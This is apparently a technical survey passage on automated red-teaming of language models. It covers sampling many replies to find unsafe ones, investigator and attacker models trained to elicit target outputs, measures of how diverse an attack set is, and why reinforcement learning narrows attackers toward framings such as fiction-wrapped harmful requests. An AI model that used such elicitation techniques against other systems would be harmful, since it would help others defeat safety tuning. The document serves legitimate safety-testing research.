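These comparisons hold the number of finished replies fixed, but not computation, so they suit a team limited by reading time. If every reply runs to its full 512 tokens, the 16-reply version of PDPS generates 94,208 tokens, as many as 184 ordinary replies. Ordinary sampling succeeded on 70% of requests with 64 replies and on more than 96% with 1,024, so 184 replies might come close to the 83% that PDPS achieved. A team that can judge many replies easily and reliably may gain much less from PDPS. The method still takes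 much less computation than generating 1,024 full replies, 8% to 29% as much according to Hajra and colleagues.

They also used the unsafe replies to tune the target further. Attacks on it then succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% after tuning on replies from ordinary sampling and 41% after tuning on replies from diverse beam search. This result supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that narrow attacks weaken safety tuning, although it concerns varied replies rather than varied attacks. PDPS usually found more unsafe replies per request than ordinary sampling, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

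All of this assumes that the team already has a prompt worth testing. Sampling more replies to a question about weapons won't show how the target handles tax advice. Hajra and colleagues found that varying both the prompt and the replies covered more kinds of failure than varying either alone.

### Models that explore another model

If nobody knows which prompts to try, a second model can propose them and keep an archive of what it has already tried. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), a "scientist" model invents tasks for the target model. The archive begins with a few trivial tasks. In each round, the scientist receives a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks, including instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the target solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty.

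The novelty test uses an embedding model to find the handful of tasks in the archive that are most similar to the proposal. The scientist then decides whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with those tasks, and can reject a proposal that only changes the names or numbers.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at about $0.10 per task. The target failed at some surprisingly easy tasks, such as three arithmetic operations in a row, but solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

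About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty test at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that they had not found all of GPT-4o's abilities. It could also mean that the test is lenient, and there is no independent count of distinct abilities to check against.

The choice of scientist made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 3.5, testing the same target for the same number of rounds, produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters, many of them more abstract or interdisciplinary. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists, because GPT-4o's run alone would have been misleading about how much there was to find. These models are now old, but newer ones presumably have their own preferences too.

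The novelty test also compares tasks, while a tester usually cares about behaviours. Two very different tasks will both enter the archive even if they expose the same weakness, such as losing track of a list of instructions. The filter can reject a task for resembling an old one, even if it exposes a new weakness. A team could make such rejections less common by including the target's answer in the comparison.

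Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start with a target output and train an attacker model, which they call an investigator, to write a prompt that produces it. The target can be an exact text or anything that meets a written criterion. The investigator is first trained on ordinary pairs of prompts and replies to predict the prompt from the reply. It then writes several prompts for the same output, and further training makes it prefer those that work better.

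In some runs, this second stage taught the investigator mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text. To find other strategies, Li and colleagues train a series of investigators, each with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target answers prompt x with text y, and q(x | y) is the average probability that the earlier investigators would write x when asked for y. The less likely the earlier investigators were to write a prompt, the more it counts as new.

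Suppose the earlier investigators would write one prompt with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.001. With λ = 0.5, the value used in the first experiment, the penalty term adds 3.1 more to the second prompt's reward than to the first's. The second prompt therefore gets the higher total reward unless it is more than 22 times less likely to produce the text. Real prompts have much smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.

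In that experiment, the target texts were continuations of ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues measured the diversity of the prompts by their entropy, which is low when a model concentrates on a few prompts. Entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.40 in the first round of reward training but averaged 1.43 over all four rounds. Later investigators used strategies such as supplying factual context that led naturally to the target text. In a separate test on 50 harmful requests, counting the best of 25 prompts for each, the first investigator succeeded on 98% and the next three on 80% to 88%. Lower success is to be expected when the reward discourages the strategy that works best.

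The penalty depends on wording, so it works poorly if an investigator has collapsed completely. Such a model gives almost all its probability to a few exact prompts, and a slight rewording of one may count as new. Li and colleagues found that their fully trained investigators sometimes had too little entropy to be useful in the penalty, so they used copies from early in training, which followed similar strategies with more varied wording.

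Li and colleagues also looked for false claims based on common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per misconception, reward training and the penalty together raised the success rate from 82% to 85% of misconceptions. Pooling the prompts from three investigators raised it to 93%. They infer that different strategies work for different misconceptions, but pooling also tripled the number of tries, which would have raised the rate anyway.

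### Choosing an approach

Farthest-first selection is a good place to start when the pool is finished and the team has a few hours to read outputs. It takes little compute, and a person can skip a garbled output in seconds. If garbage fills much of the sample, or the team also wants to estimate how common each behaviour is, one of the randomised rules is better. DPPs suit pools of up to a few thousand outputs. Density-corrected draws can handle far larger pools if the embeddings still separate the behaviours after compression to a few dimensions. K-means is more convenient when the team wants to describe the pool as a set of groups.

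Before relying on a selection rule, the team can test it by mixing 20 known examples of an unusual behaviour into the pool and counting how many each rule selects. If farthest-first selection picks one and a random draw of the same size picks none, the embedding is probably the problem, and a different selection rule is unlikely to help much.

When the pool is too narrow, the best remedy depends on what the team already knows. If it has a dangerous request and wants to know whether the target ever complies, it should sample many replies, using PDPS if people have to read them. If it doesn't know what to ask, it can use a model that invents tasks, preferably more than one. An investigator like Li and colleagues' is useful once the team can describe a failure and wants different prompts that cause it.

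## Measuring how diverse a set of attacks is

After an attacker model has written a thousand prompts, its developers need to know whether it found many weaknesses or one. Reading every prompt is slow, so most papers report a diversity score, but there is no standard one. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* and mainly use average cosine distance because it is the most common choice. Using a different score can lead to a different conclusion about how diverse the same attacks are.

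### Word overlap

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that researchers devised for machine translation. BLEU takes the runs of one, two, three and four words in a text and finds what share of each also occurs in a set of reference texts. It then combines the four shares into a geometric mean, with a penalty for very short texts. Self-BLEU uses the other attacks as the references:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σ BLEU(xᵢ, all attacks except xᵢ)

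Here n is the number of attacks. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means less repetition. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses it this way on sets of ten outputs per prompt. Other papers report 1 − Self-BLEU, so a higher number means more diversity.

Self-BLEU misses repetition when the same idea is reworded. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations, including a walk without the dog. The other rearranges a single statement four times, yet it scores 0.593 against 0.486 for the first set, on a reversed scale where higher means more diverse.

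Self-BLEU also doesn't measure how many times each attack is repeated. A text has a BLEU of 1 if the set contains even one other copy of it, so 500 different attacks that each appear twice get the same Self-BLEU as 1,000 copies of one attack.

### Average distance

Mean pairwise distance compares embeddings instead of words:

mean distance = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of attacks, and d is usually the cosine distance. Paraphrases have similar embeddings, so they lower the score even if they share few words. But the score also depends on the attacks' length and goals, which have little to do with variety of method. Longer texts tend to have closer embeddings, and attacks with different goals have embeddings that are further apart even if they use the same method.

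The mean distance is also a poor measure of how many modes a set contains. If a large set divides evenly among k completely unrelated modes, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. It is 0.5 for two modes, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, so it barely changes between ten and twenty. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out this flattening in *The Vendi Score*.

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that a set with poor diversity can have the highest possible average pairwise distance. For 16 points in a square, placing four at each corner gives the maximum average, 0.91, while spreading them over the whole square gives only 0.71.

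### Categories covered

A team can also sort the attacks into categories, such as types of harm or types of trick, and count the categories that contain at least one attack. This count is the same whether a category holds one attack or a thousand. Entropy takes the proportions into account:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the categories, and p is the share of attacks in each. Ecologists use exp(H) as an effective number of species. If 200 attacks divide evenly among four categories, exp(H) is 4. If 185 fall into one category and five into each of the other three, exp(H) is 1.4, although the attacks still cover four categories.

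These numbers are easy to explain, but they depend on the list of categories. An attack of an unforeseen kind goes into the wrong category or into "other". They also don't measure variety within a category, so 50 copies each of four attacks, one from each category, score as well as 200 different attacks spread evenly over the same four categories. Someone also has to label the attacks or train a classifier to do it.

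### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng wanted an effective number that needs no categories. Their calculation starts with K, the same matrix of pairwise similarities that a DPP uses. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the category shares:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction in the embedding space. If the attacks form groups of identical texts and the groups have no similarity to each other, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set, and the Vendi score equals exp(H) for those groups. The score is 1 if all the attacks are identical and n if no two have any similarity.

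*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores with a parameter, the order q, that controls how much small groups count. For a set of 90 copies of one attack and 10 copies of an unrelated one, the ordinary score (order 1) is 1.38. It rises to 1.6 at order 0.5 and falls to 1.11 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue matters. A low order seems better suited to red teaming, because a weakness that the attacker rarely exploits may still be serious.

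### A case where the measures disagree

Suppose ten attacks form two groups of five identical texts, with a distance of 1 between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, the 25 that cross between groups have distance 1 and the rest have distance 0, so the mean distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. The matrix K/10 has two nonzero eigenvalues of 0.5 each, which gives a Vendi score of 2.

Now suppose there are ten attacks, and every two of them are 25/45 apart. The mean distance is again 0.56. But K/10 has one eigenvalue of 0.5, which reflects what the attacks share, and nine of 1/18, which reflect how they differ. The entropy is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 18 = log 6, so the Vendi score is 6.

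| Measure | Two groups of copies | Ten evenly spaced attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 6 |
| Self-BLEU | 1 (the worst possible) | depends on the wording |
| Categories covered | at most 2 | 1 to 10, depending on the list |

Mean distance can't distinguish an attacker that alternates between two prompts from one that writes ten different ones. The Vendi score can, but a score of 6 doesn't mean there are six kinds of attack. The score also grows with the size of the set, so Vendi scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. If ten attacks score 6, a hundred with the same spacing would score about 25.

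The measures also disagree, though less sharply, on real attackers. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two trained attackers that each succeeded about 87% of the time. The mean distance between successful attacks was 0.360 for the first and 0.378 for the second, which is 5% higher. Their rescaled Vendi scores were 0.076 and 0.110, a difference of 45%.

The Vendi score can fall when a set becomes more spread out. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle further from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. With cosine similarity, two embeddings that point in exactly opposite directions have a Vendi score of 1, as if they were identical, because reversing an embedding's direction doesn't change the eigenvalues. Text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions, so this probably matters little for attack prompts.

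Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for any diversity measure. The measure should rise when some distances between items grow and none shrink, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly as the distances change. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute.

*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical measure that meets the three requirements when distances are straight-line. It puts an identical bump around each point and measures their combined volume, counting any overlap once. A single point scores 1, and two points at distance r score 1 + r/√(r² + 4σ²), which approaches 2 as they move apart. The user chooses the scale σ, and a poor choice could make all the attacks look distinct or alike.

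Extra copies don't change this score. An attacker that writes one prompt 99% of the time and another 1% of the time gets the same score as an attacker that writes each half the time, provided both prompts appear in the sample. The score is therefore fine for measuring what an attacker has found, but it is a poor warning of mode collapse.

### Tests against known differences and human ratings

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets whose diversity they controlled. In the main test, each set contained 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked five sets in the right order. A correlation of 1 between the measure's ranking and the right order means a perfect ranking.

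Averaged over the three properties, the Vendi score reached 0.77, and Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, had the best result at 0.88. Mean distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its results also depended on the embedding model. With their main model, it detected the number of topics and the evenness of coverage poorly, but with another it detected both reasonably well.

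To detect the number of topics, they recommend the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. This would be a bad way to measure the diversity of an attacker that repeats itself, because the score is zero whenever every text has an exact copy, no matter how many different texts there are. Wikipedia topics are also easier to tell apart than tricks in attack prompts, so the measures may rank differently on attack prompts.

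Comparing scores with human judgement is a more direct test, but people don't agree very well about diversity either. Zhang and colleagues had five people with linguistic training choose the more diverse set in each of 70 pairs, with four sentences per set. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On average they made the same choice as GPT-4o 80.6% of the time, so the researchers used GPT-4o's ratings to test 12 measures on about 5,200 pairs.

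Self-BLEU, based on runs of up to three words, agreed with GPT-4o on 48% to 53% of pairs, depending on which model had written the sentences, which is about chance level. The embedding measures agreed much more often, on 72% to 80% of pairs for average cosine similarity and 73% to 81% for the Vendi score. The small gap between these two is expected because a set of four sentences has little room for the groupings that make them differ.

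Most of Self-BLEU's disagreements with GPT-4o were over nonsensical sentences. The two agreed 67% to 74% of the time on well-written sentences, but only 28% to 40% of the time on illogical or scrambled ones. The evidence for the lower figures is weaker, because GPT-4o was told not to treat nonsense as diverse and the human check covered only well-written sets. On another task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, Self-BLEU and the Vendi score each agreed with GPT-4o 77% of the time.

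Results for longer texts are mixed. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports that both word overlap and cosine similarity correlated strongly with human ratings of stories. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories, for 30 prompts and three generation methods. A learned diversity score matched the human ranking of the methods better than cosine distance did. A ranking of only three methods is weak evidence, and the researchers suspect that the raters gave low diversity marks to badly written stories even when the stories differed.

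*Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) compared DCScore, an embedding-based measure, with the judgements of three people who compared sets of texts generated at different temperatures. When many texts began with the same words, people ignored the opening and judged the rest. DCScore still counted the opening, and its agreement with their judgements fell. An attacker that begins every prompt with a stock opening could therefore look less varied by such a measure than it would to a reader.

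The raters in these studies judged stories, everyday sentences and other ordinary text. Beutel and colleagues came closest to a human check on attacks when they informally read the output of an attacker trained with a bonus for novelty. They found that, despite seemingly high diversity scores, the attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye". A team that reports a diversity score should at least read a random sample of the scored attacks.

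### Counting only successful attacks

None of these measures reflects whether an attack works, and most of them give random text high scores. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the reversed Self-BLEU score rose from 0.80 to 0.97. Even an embedding-based Vendi score rose slightly, from 2.67 to 2.72.

The same problem affects comparisons of attackers. In one experiment by Beutel and colleagues, an untrained attacker had a diversity of 0.24 and succeeded 1% of the time, while an attacker trained only for success had a diversity of 0.02 and succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers averaged diversity over all attacks, so the 0.24 comes almost entirely from failed ones.

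Zhao and colleagues computed diversity on successful attacks only, counting an attack as successful if the judge gave the answer at least a 50% probability of being unsafe. This filter also admits attacks whose answers the judge wrongly rates as unsafe. Their untrained attacker had a mean distance of 0.018, lower than the 0.031 of the attacker trained only for success. But the untrained attacker succeeded only once in a thousand tries, which probably left too few successes for a reliable score, so the lower distance doesn't prove that its range of attacks was narrow.

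A diversity score should also be reported with a success rate, because an attacker can often produce more diverse attacks by succeeding less often. When Zhao and colleagues set their attacker to succeed on 87%, 69% and 49% of tries, the mean distance between successful attacks rose from 0.378 to 0.391 and then 0.402. To compare their attacker fairly with another method, they tuned that method to reach similar success rates.

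The number of queries matters most for counts of categories. If one success in 500 belongs to a rare category, a sample of 100 successes has an 18% chance of including that category, and a sample of 1,000 has an 86% chance. To compare how varied two attackers' successes are, a team should draw the same number of successes at random from each. To compare how much the attackers find with a limited number of queries, it should instead give both the same number of queries and count everything they find.

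### Estimating what remains unseen

A team with 200 successes may want to know whether to keep the attacker running. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the categories that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next success is new ≈ f₁/N

Here f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and N is the number of successes. If 8 categories appear exactly once among 200 successes, the next success has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new category.

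To see why, suppose one of the 200 successes had been drawn after the other 199. It would have added a new category only if none of the others shared its category. This is true of 8 of the 200, so the last success would have added a new category about 4% of the time.

The estimate is a probability, so it doesn't show how many categories are missing. The 4% could belong to a single unseen category or to hundreds of very rare ones. At that rate, another 200 successes should reveal at most about eight new categories. But the estimate could easily be off by a couple of percentage points, because so few categories appeared only once.

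The estimate also depends on how broad the categories are. It is 100% if every success has its own category, and it soon falls to zero if all the successes fit into three.

The estimate also assumes that the successes are independent draws from one fixed policy. The policy changes during training, so the team should freeze one version of the attacker and sample from it.

Even then, the estimate covers only what this attacker would find. If a collapsed attacker produces 200 successes in one category, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, even if the target has a hundred other weaknesses. One way to check is to run a second attacker, trained differently, and measure what share of its successes fall into categories the original attacker never reached. If the share is large, the original attacker's low Good–Turing estimate reflects how narrowly it searched and shouldn't be taken as evidence that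 the target is safe.

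## Why maximising reward narrows the attacks

An attacker model can narrow to one kind of attack even when its training works as intended, partly because a policy gets the highest reward by repeating its best prompt. Training narrows the attacks further because it reinforces common attacks more than rare ones that work just as well.

### Repeating the best prompt scores highest

The expected reward, Σ π(x) r(x), is linear in the policy. Raising a prompt's probability by 0.01 adds 0.01 × r(x) to the sum, no matter how often the attacker already writes that prompt, so the hundredth copy of an attack gets the same reward as the first.

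The highest-scoring policy therefore drops even a prompt that is nearly as good as the best one. If prompt A works 90% of the time and prompt B, which exposes a different weakness, works 89% of the time, a policy that writes each half the time has an expected reward of 0.895, while one that writes only A has 0.9. Maximising reward removes B, so the testers miss the weakness it exposes.

If attacks A and B work equally often, the reward doesn't favour either one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that a model solving a maths problem can reach the highest expected reward with any mixture of correct solutions, or by always giving the same one. Similarly, the reward gives an attacker no reason to keep a second attack or to drop it, so if the attacker drops it, the cause must be the training process.

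How often exact ties occur depends on whether the target samples its answers. In Tava's experiment, the target always gives its most probable answer, so a prompt either always or never works against a given version of it. If the target samples its answers, most prompts work some of the time, and two prompts rarely have exactly the same success rate.

### How an early lead grows

To see what training does to tied prompts, suppose the attacker has a separate score zᵢ for each prompt and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

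pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ and lowers every other probability in proportion to its size. The expected reward then changes at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the mean reward under the current policy. Gradient ascent, the standard way to increase a quantity in small steps, changes each score zᵢ at this rate.

The factor pᵢ appears because the attacker is trained on the prompts it samples. If it samples A twice as often as B, training has twice as many chances to reinforce A.

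The logarithm of p₁/p₂ equals z₁ − z₂, so it changes at the rate p₁(r₁ − r̄) − p₂(r₂ − r̄), as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show. If both prompts always work, r₁ and r₂ are 1 and the rate simplifies to

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄)

This is positive whenever the first prompt is more common and some attacks still fail, so the first prompt becomes even more common relative to the second, although the two are equally good.

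For example, suppose an attacker can write only three prompts. A and B always work and C never does. The attacker starts by writing A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%. Following the equations gives these results, with training time in arbitrary units:

| Training time | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 |
| 10 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| 33 | 89% | 9% | 2% | 10 |

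B becomes more common at first because both A and B displace C. Once C is nearly gone, A can grow only by displacing B.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable and that the ratio grows exponentially. The example supports the first claim but not the second. The factor 1 − r̄ shrinks as the success rate rises, so the ratio grows more and more slowly, eventually as roughly the square root of training time. Some of B may therefore remain if training stops soon after the success rate levels off. If safety tuning of the target keeps making some attacks fail, the mean reward stays lower and the drift can continue.

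Real attackers use one network for all prompts rather than a separate score for each, so an update that makes one prompt more likely also affects similar prompts. The calculation is therefore more realistic when applied to whole modes, such as all prompts that present a request as fiction. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis this way, though still under idealised assumptions.

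Collapse is hard to reverse when attacks are sampled in small groups. If one type of attack makes up 1% of an attacker's output, a group of 16 attacks has an 85% chance of not including it. At 0.1%, the chance is 98%. A type that doesn't appear earns no reward, so the attacker rarely gets a chance to relearn it. Random sampling can also start a collapse, because one of two equally common types will usually appear more often in the first few groups.

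Sinha and colleagues tested their diagnosis by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose all 16 attacks in a group succeed, 12 using method A and 4 using method B. Each A attack then gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B attack gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the rewards for each method total 16. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training settled mostly on one region, while training with the divided rewards covered all four. Applying this to attacks would require a way to decide which attacks use the same method.

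### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty keeps the attacker close to its starting model. The quantity to maximise becomes

Σ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π ‖ q)

where q is the starting model's distribution and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy comes from rewriting this expression as

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*), with p*(x) = q(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in p* add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is p*. This is the starting distribution with each prompt's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

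GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare pairs of outputs. Z cancels, which leaves

p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = q(x₁)/q(x₂) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes two attacks equally often, and their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. The best policy then depends heavily on β:

| β | How many times more often the best policy writes the better attack |
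|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, the attacker should almost never write the second attack, although it works 80% of the time.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. This is true but of little use to testers, since that probability can be very small. If the attacker writes the second attack once for every 22,000 copies of the first, a sample of 1,000 attacks has only about a 4% chance of containing it.

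If two attacks earn the same reward, the exponential term is 1 and the best policy keeps their starting ratio at every value of β. An attack that begins 100 times rarer than another stays 100 times rarer. To become as common, it needs a reward β log 100 higher, which is 0.23 when β is 0.05. If reward is the success rate and the common attack works 60% of the time, the rare one must work 83% of the time. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the required difference to about 0.05, but it also makes the policy discard attacks that are only slightly worse than the best.

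GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula predicts a preference for 1, but it can't explain why a run would settle on 2. An early lead for 2 that grew during training probably contributed.

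The researchers then gave the less likely correct answer enough extra reward to cancel the starting model's bias toward the other one. In the earlier example, the rarer attack would receive the missing 0.23. Many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still answered in the right format. But the method only evens out individual outputs, so a trick with 1,000 successful wordings would still appear 1,000 times as often as a trick with one.

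The direction of the penalty matters less than researchers have often assumed. Some methods use KL(q ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ q), on the theory that this makes the trained model cover everything the starting model could write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under either penalty keeps the starting model's probability ratio between equally rewarded outputs.

These results describe the best possible policy, which a real network may not be able to represent. When every attack gets a reward of either 0 or 1 and β is very small, p* is close to the starting distribution with the failures removed. To match that distribution exactly, the network would have to generate every successful attack in its original proportion and no unsuccessful ones. Generating one successful attack reliably may be much easier.

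*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a small KL penalty weight, β, can favour a narrow policy over a varied one when both are imperfect. Suppose the varied policy succeeds 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the starting model, while the narrow one succeeds 97% of the time and has a divergence of 5. The narrow policy earns 0.02 more reward but incurs 4β more penalty, so it scores higher whenever β is below 0.005. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and doesn't establish the penalty weight at which a particular attacker would collapse.

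This fits the collapse onto the word "invisible" that Perez and colleagues saw in 2022 with the weakest penalty they tried. A stronger penalty can preserve more of the starting model's variety, but it also preserves its habits, including attacks that don't work.

### What group normalisation does to rare successes

GRPO, the training method that Tava used, scores each attack relative to the others in its group. If a share s of the group succeeds and the reward is 0 or 1, the mean reward is s and the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)). Each success then scores √((1 − s)/s) and each failure scores −√(s/(1 − s)). In a group of 16, this gives:

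| Successes | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.9 |

When only one attack succeeds, it scores 15 times as high as each successful attack does when 15 succeed. This helps the attacker learn from requests that it can rarely get the target to answer. But the score depends only on how many attacks succeed, not on how they differ, so it doesn't protect unusual attacks. If seven successes present the request as fiction and one asks for a translation, all eight score +1, and fiction gets seven times as much reinforcement in total as translation.

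The large score for a lone success may speed up narrowing early in training. When nearly every attack fails, training strongly reinforces the first method that works, so that method appears more often in the next round.

Later in training, the normalisation discourages the attacker from trying new methods. Suppose the usual method succeeds 15 times and the attacker's one attempt at something new fails. That attempt scores −3.9, while each success scores +0.26. Even a new method that works 30% of the time would score about −2 on average in groups with a 90% success rate. Training would make the attacker use it less, although testers would want to know about a weakness that can be exploited that often.

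Once all 16 attacks on an easy request succeed, their scores fall to zero and the narrowing can stop, but this can't bring back attacks that have already disappeared.

### Evidence from problems with several right answers

Attack methods are hard to count objectively, so d'Aliberti and colleagues studied ordinary problems with several correct answers, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. For each problem in their benchmark, ModeBench, a program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. Two answers that give the same solution in different words therefore count as one mode.

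Diversity here is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If qᵢ is the share of correct answers that use solution i, this probability is 1 − Σ qᵢ². With two solutions, it is 0.5 when they are equally common and 0.18 when one makes up 90% of the correct answers. The measure only counts correct answers, so it doesn't rise just because the model becomes more accurate.

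Training Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three methods reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was in a programming task, where the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but only 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so this division can't be the sole cause of narrowing.

Drawing more samples may not help much once a model has narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, answered some of the problems 512 times each. The programming problems had several hundred valid solutions on average, but the model found between one and four. This experiment didn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the training may not have caused the narrowness. Different models tended to produce different solutions, and combining answers from two models covered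 more solutions than either alone. A team with two trained attackers might likewise get a wider range of attacks by combining their outputs.

Another method stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on the stored examples equally often. It improved both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes. This supports the idea that rare solutions disappear partly because the model stops training on them. An attacker could use this method only with a reliable way to tell attack methods apart, as ModeBench's checking programs do for solutions.

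### Attempts to preserve randomness

Most of the attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues sampled from their narrowed attacker presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker's penalty weight was 0.1, twenty times the value in Tava's experiment. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because the rewards differ and GRPO rescales them, but the result suggests that a larger weight isn't enough by itself to prevent narrowing.

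The attack reward in this experiment was graded from 0 to 1. A judge model rated the target's answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the request (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d), and the reward was a(c + d)/200. An answer rated 10, 8 and 8 earns 0.8, while one rated 10, 8 and 6 earns 0.7. A slightly more detailed answer can therefore raise the reward enough for the policy to strongly prefer the attack that produced it. A second reward was based on the attacker's prompt, including its coherence and whether it followed the assigned strategy.

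The team tried two remedies for the attacker's falling entropy, which they measured at each token. This entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is much more likely than the rest.

The first remedy added a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker usually sets up its framing. The bonus applied only when average entropy fell below 2.0, and it was larger when the attacker's rewards were low. The bonus was hard to tune. Entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it rose out of control and the attacks became incoherent.

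The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales token updates instead of adding a bonus. It estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then strengthens one kind of update and weakens the other to keep entropy roughly constant. Here it adjusted updates by at most about 12%, because the estimated effects were already close to balanced.

To compare the remedies, the researchers trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for each test request:

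| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but reduced the success rate by about ten points. The lower success rate may explain part of the added variety, since Zhao and colleagues also found more variety when they set their attacker to succeed less often. OPEFO maintained the success rate but did not change the mean distance.

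The team read the attacks and found that neither remedy had produced fundamentally different strategies. With OPEFO, the attacker still relied almost entirely on thrillers and crime novels. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting.

Entropy over wording can be high even when there is only one strategy. An attacker that uses one strategy with 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9. One that uses ten equally likely strategies, each with one fixed wording, has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3. An entropy bonus therefore rewards varied wording but does not specifically reward finding another weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a useful bonus would have to reward different strategies or meanings.

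The comparison has no untrained attacker, so it doesn't measure how much training reduced diversity. The evidence for a decline comes from the fall in entropy during training and from reading the attacks. The three attackers also trained against a fixed target, so the table doesn't show how the remedies would perform in co-training.

### Measuring the decline over 12 rounds

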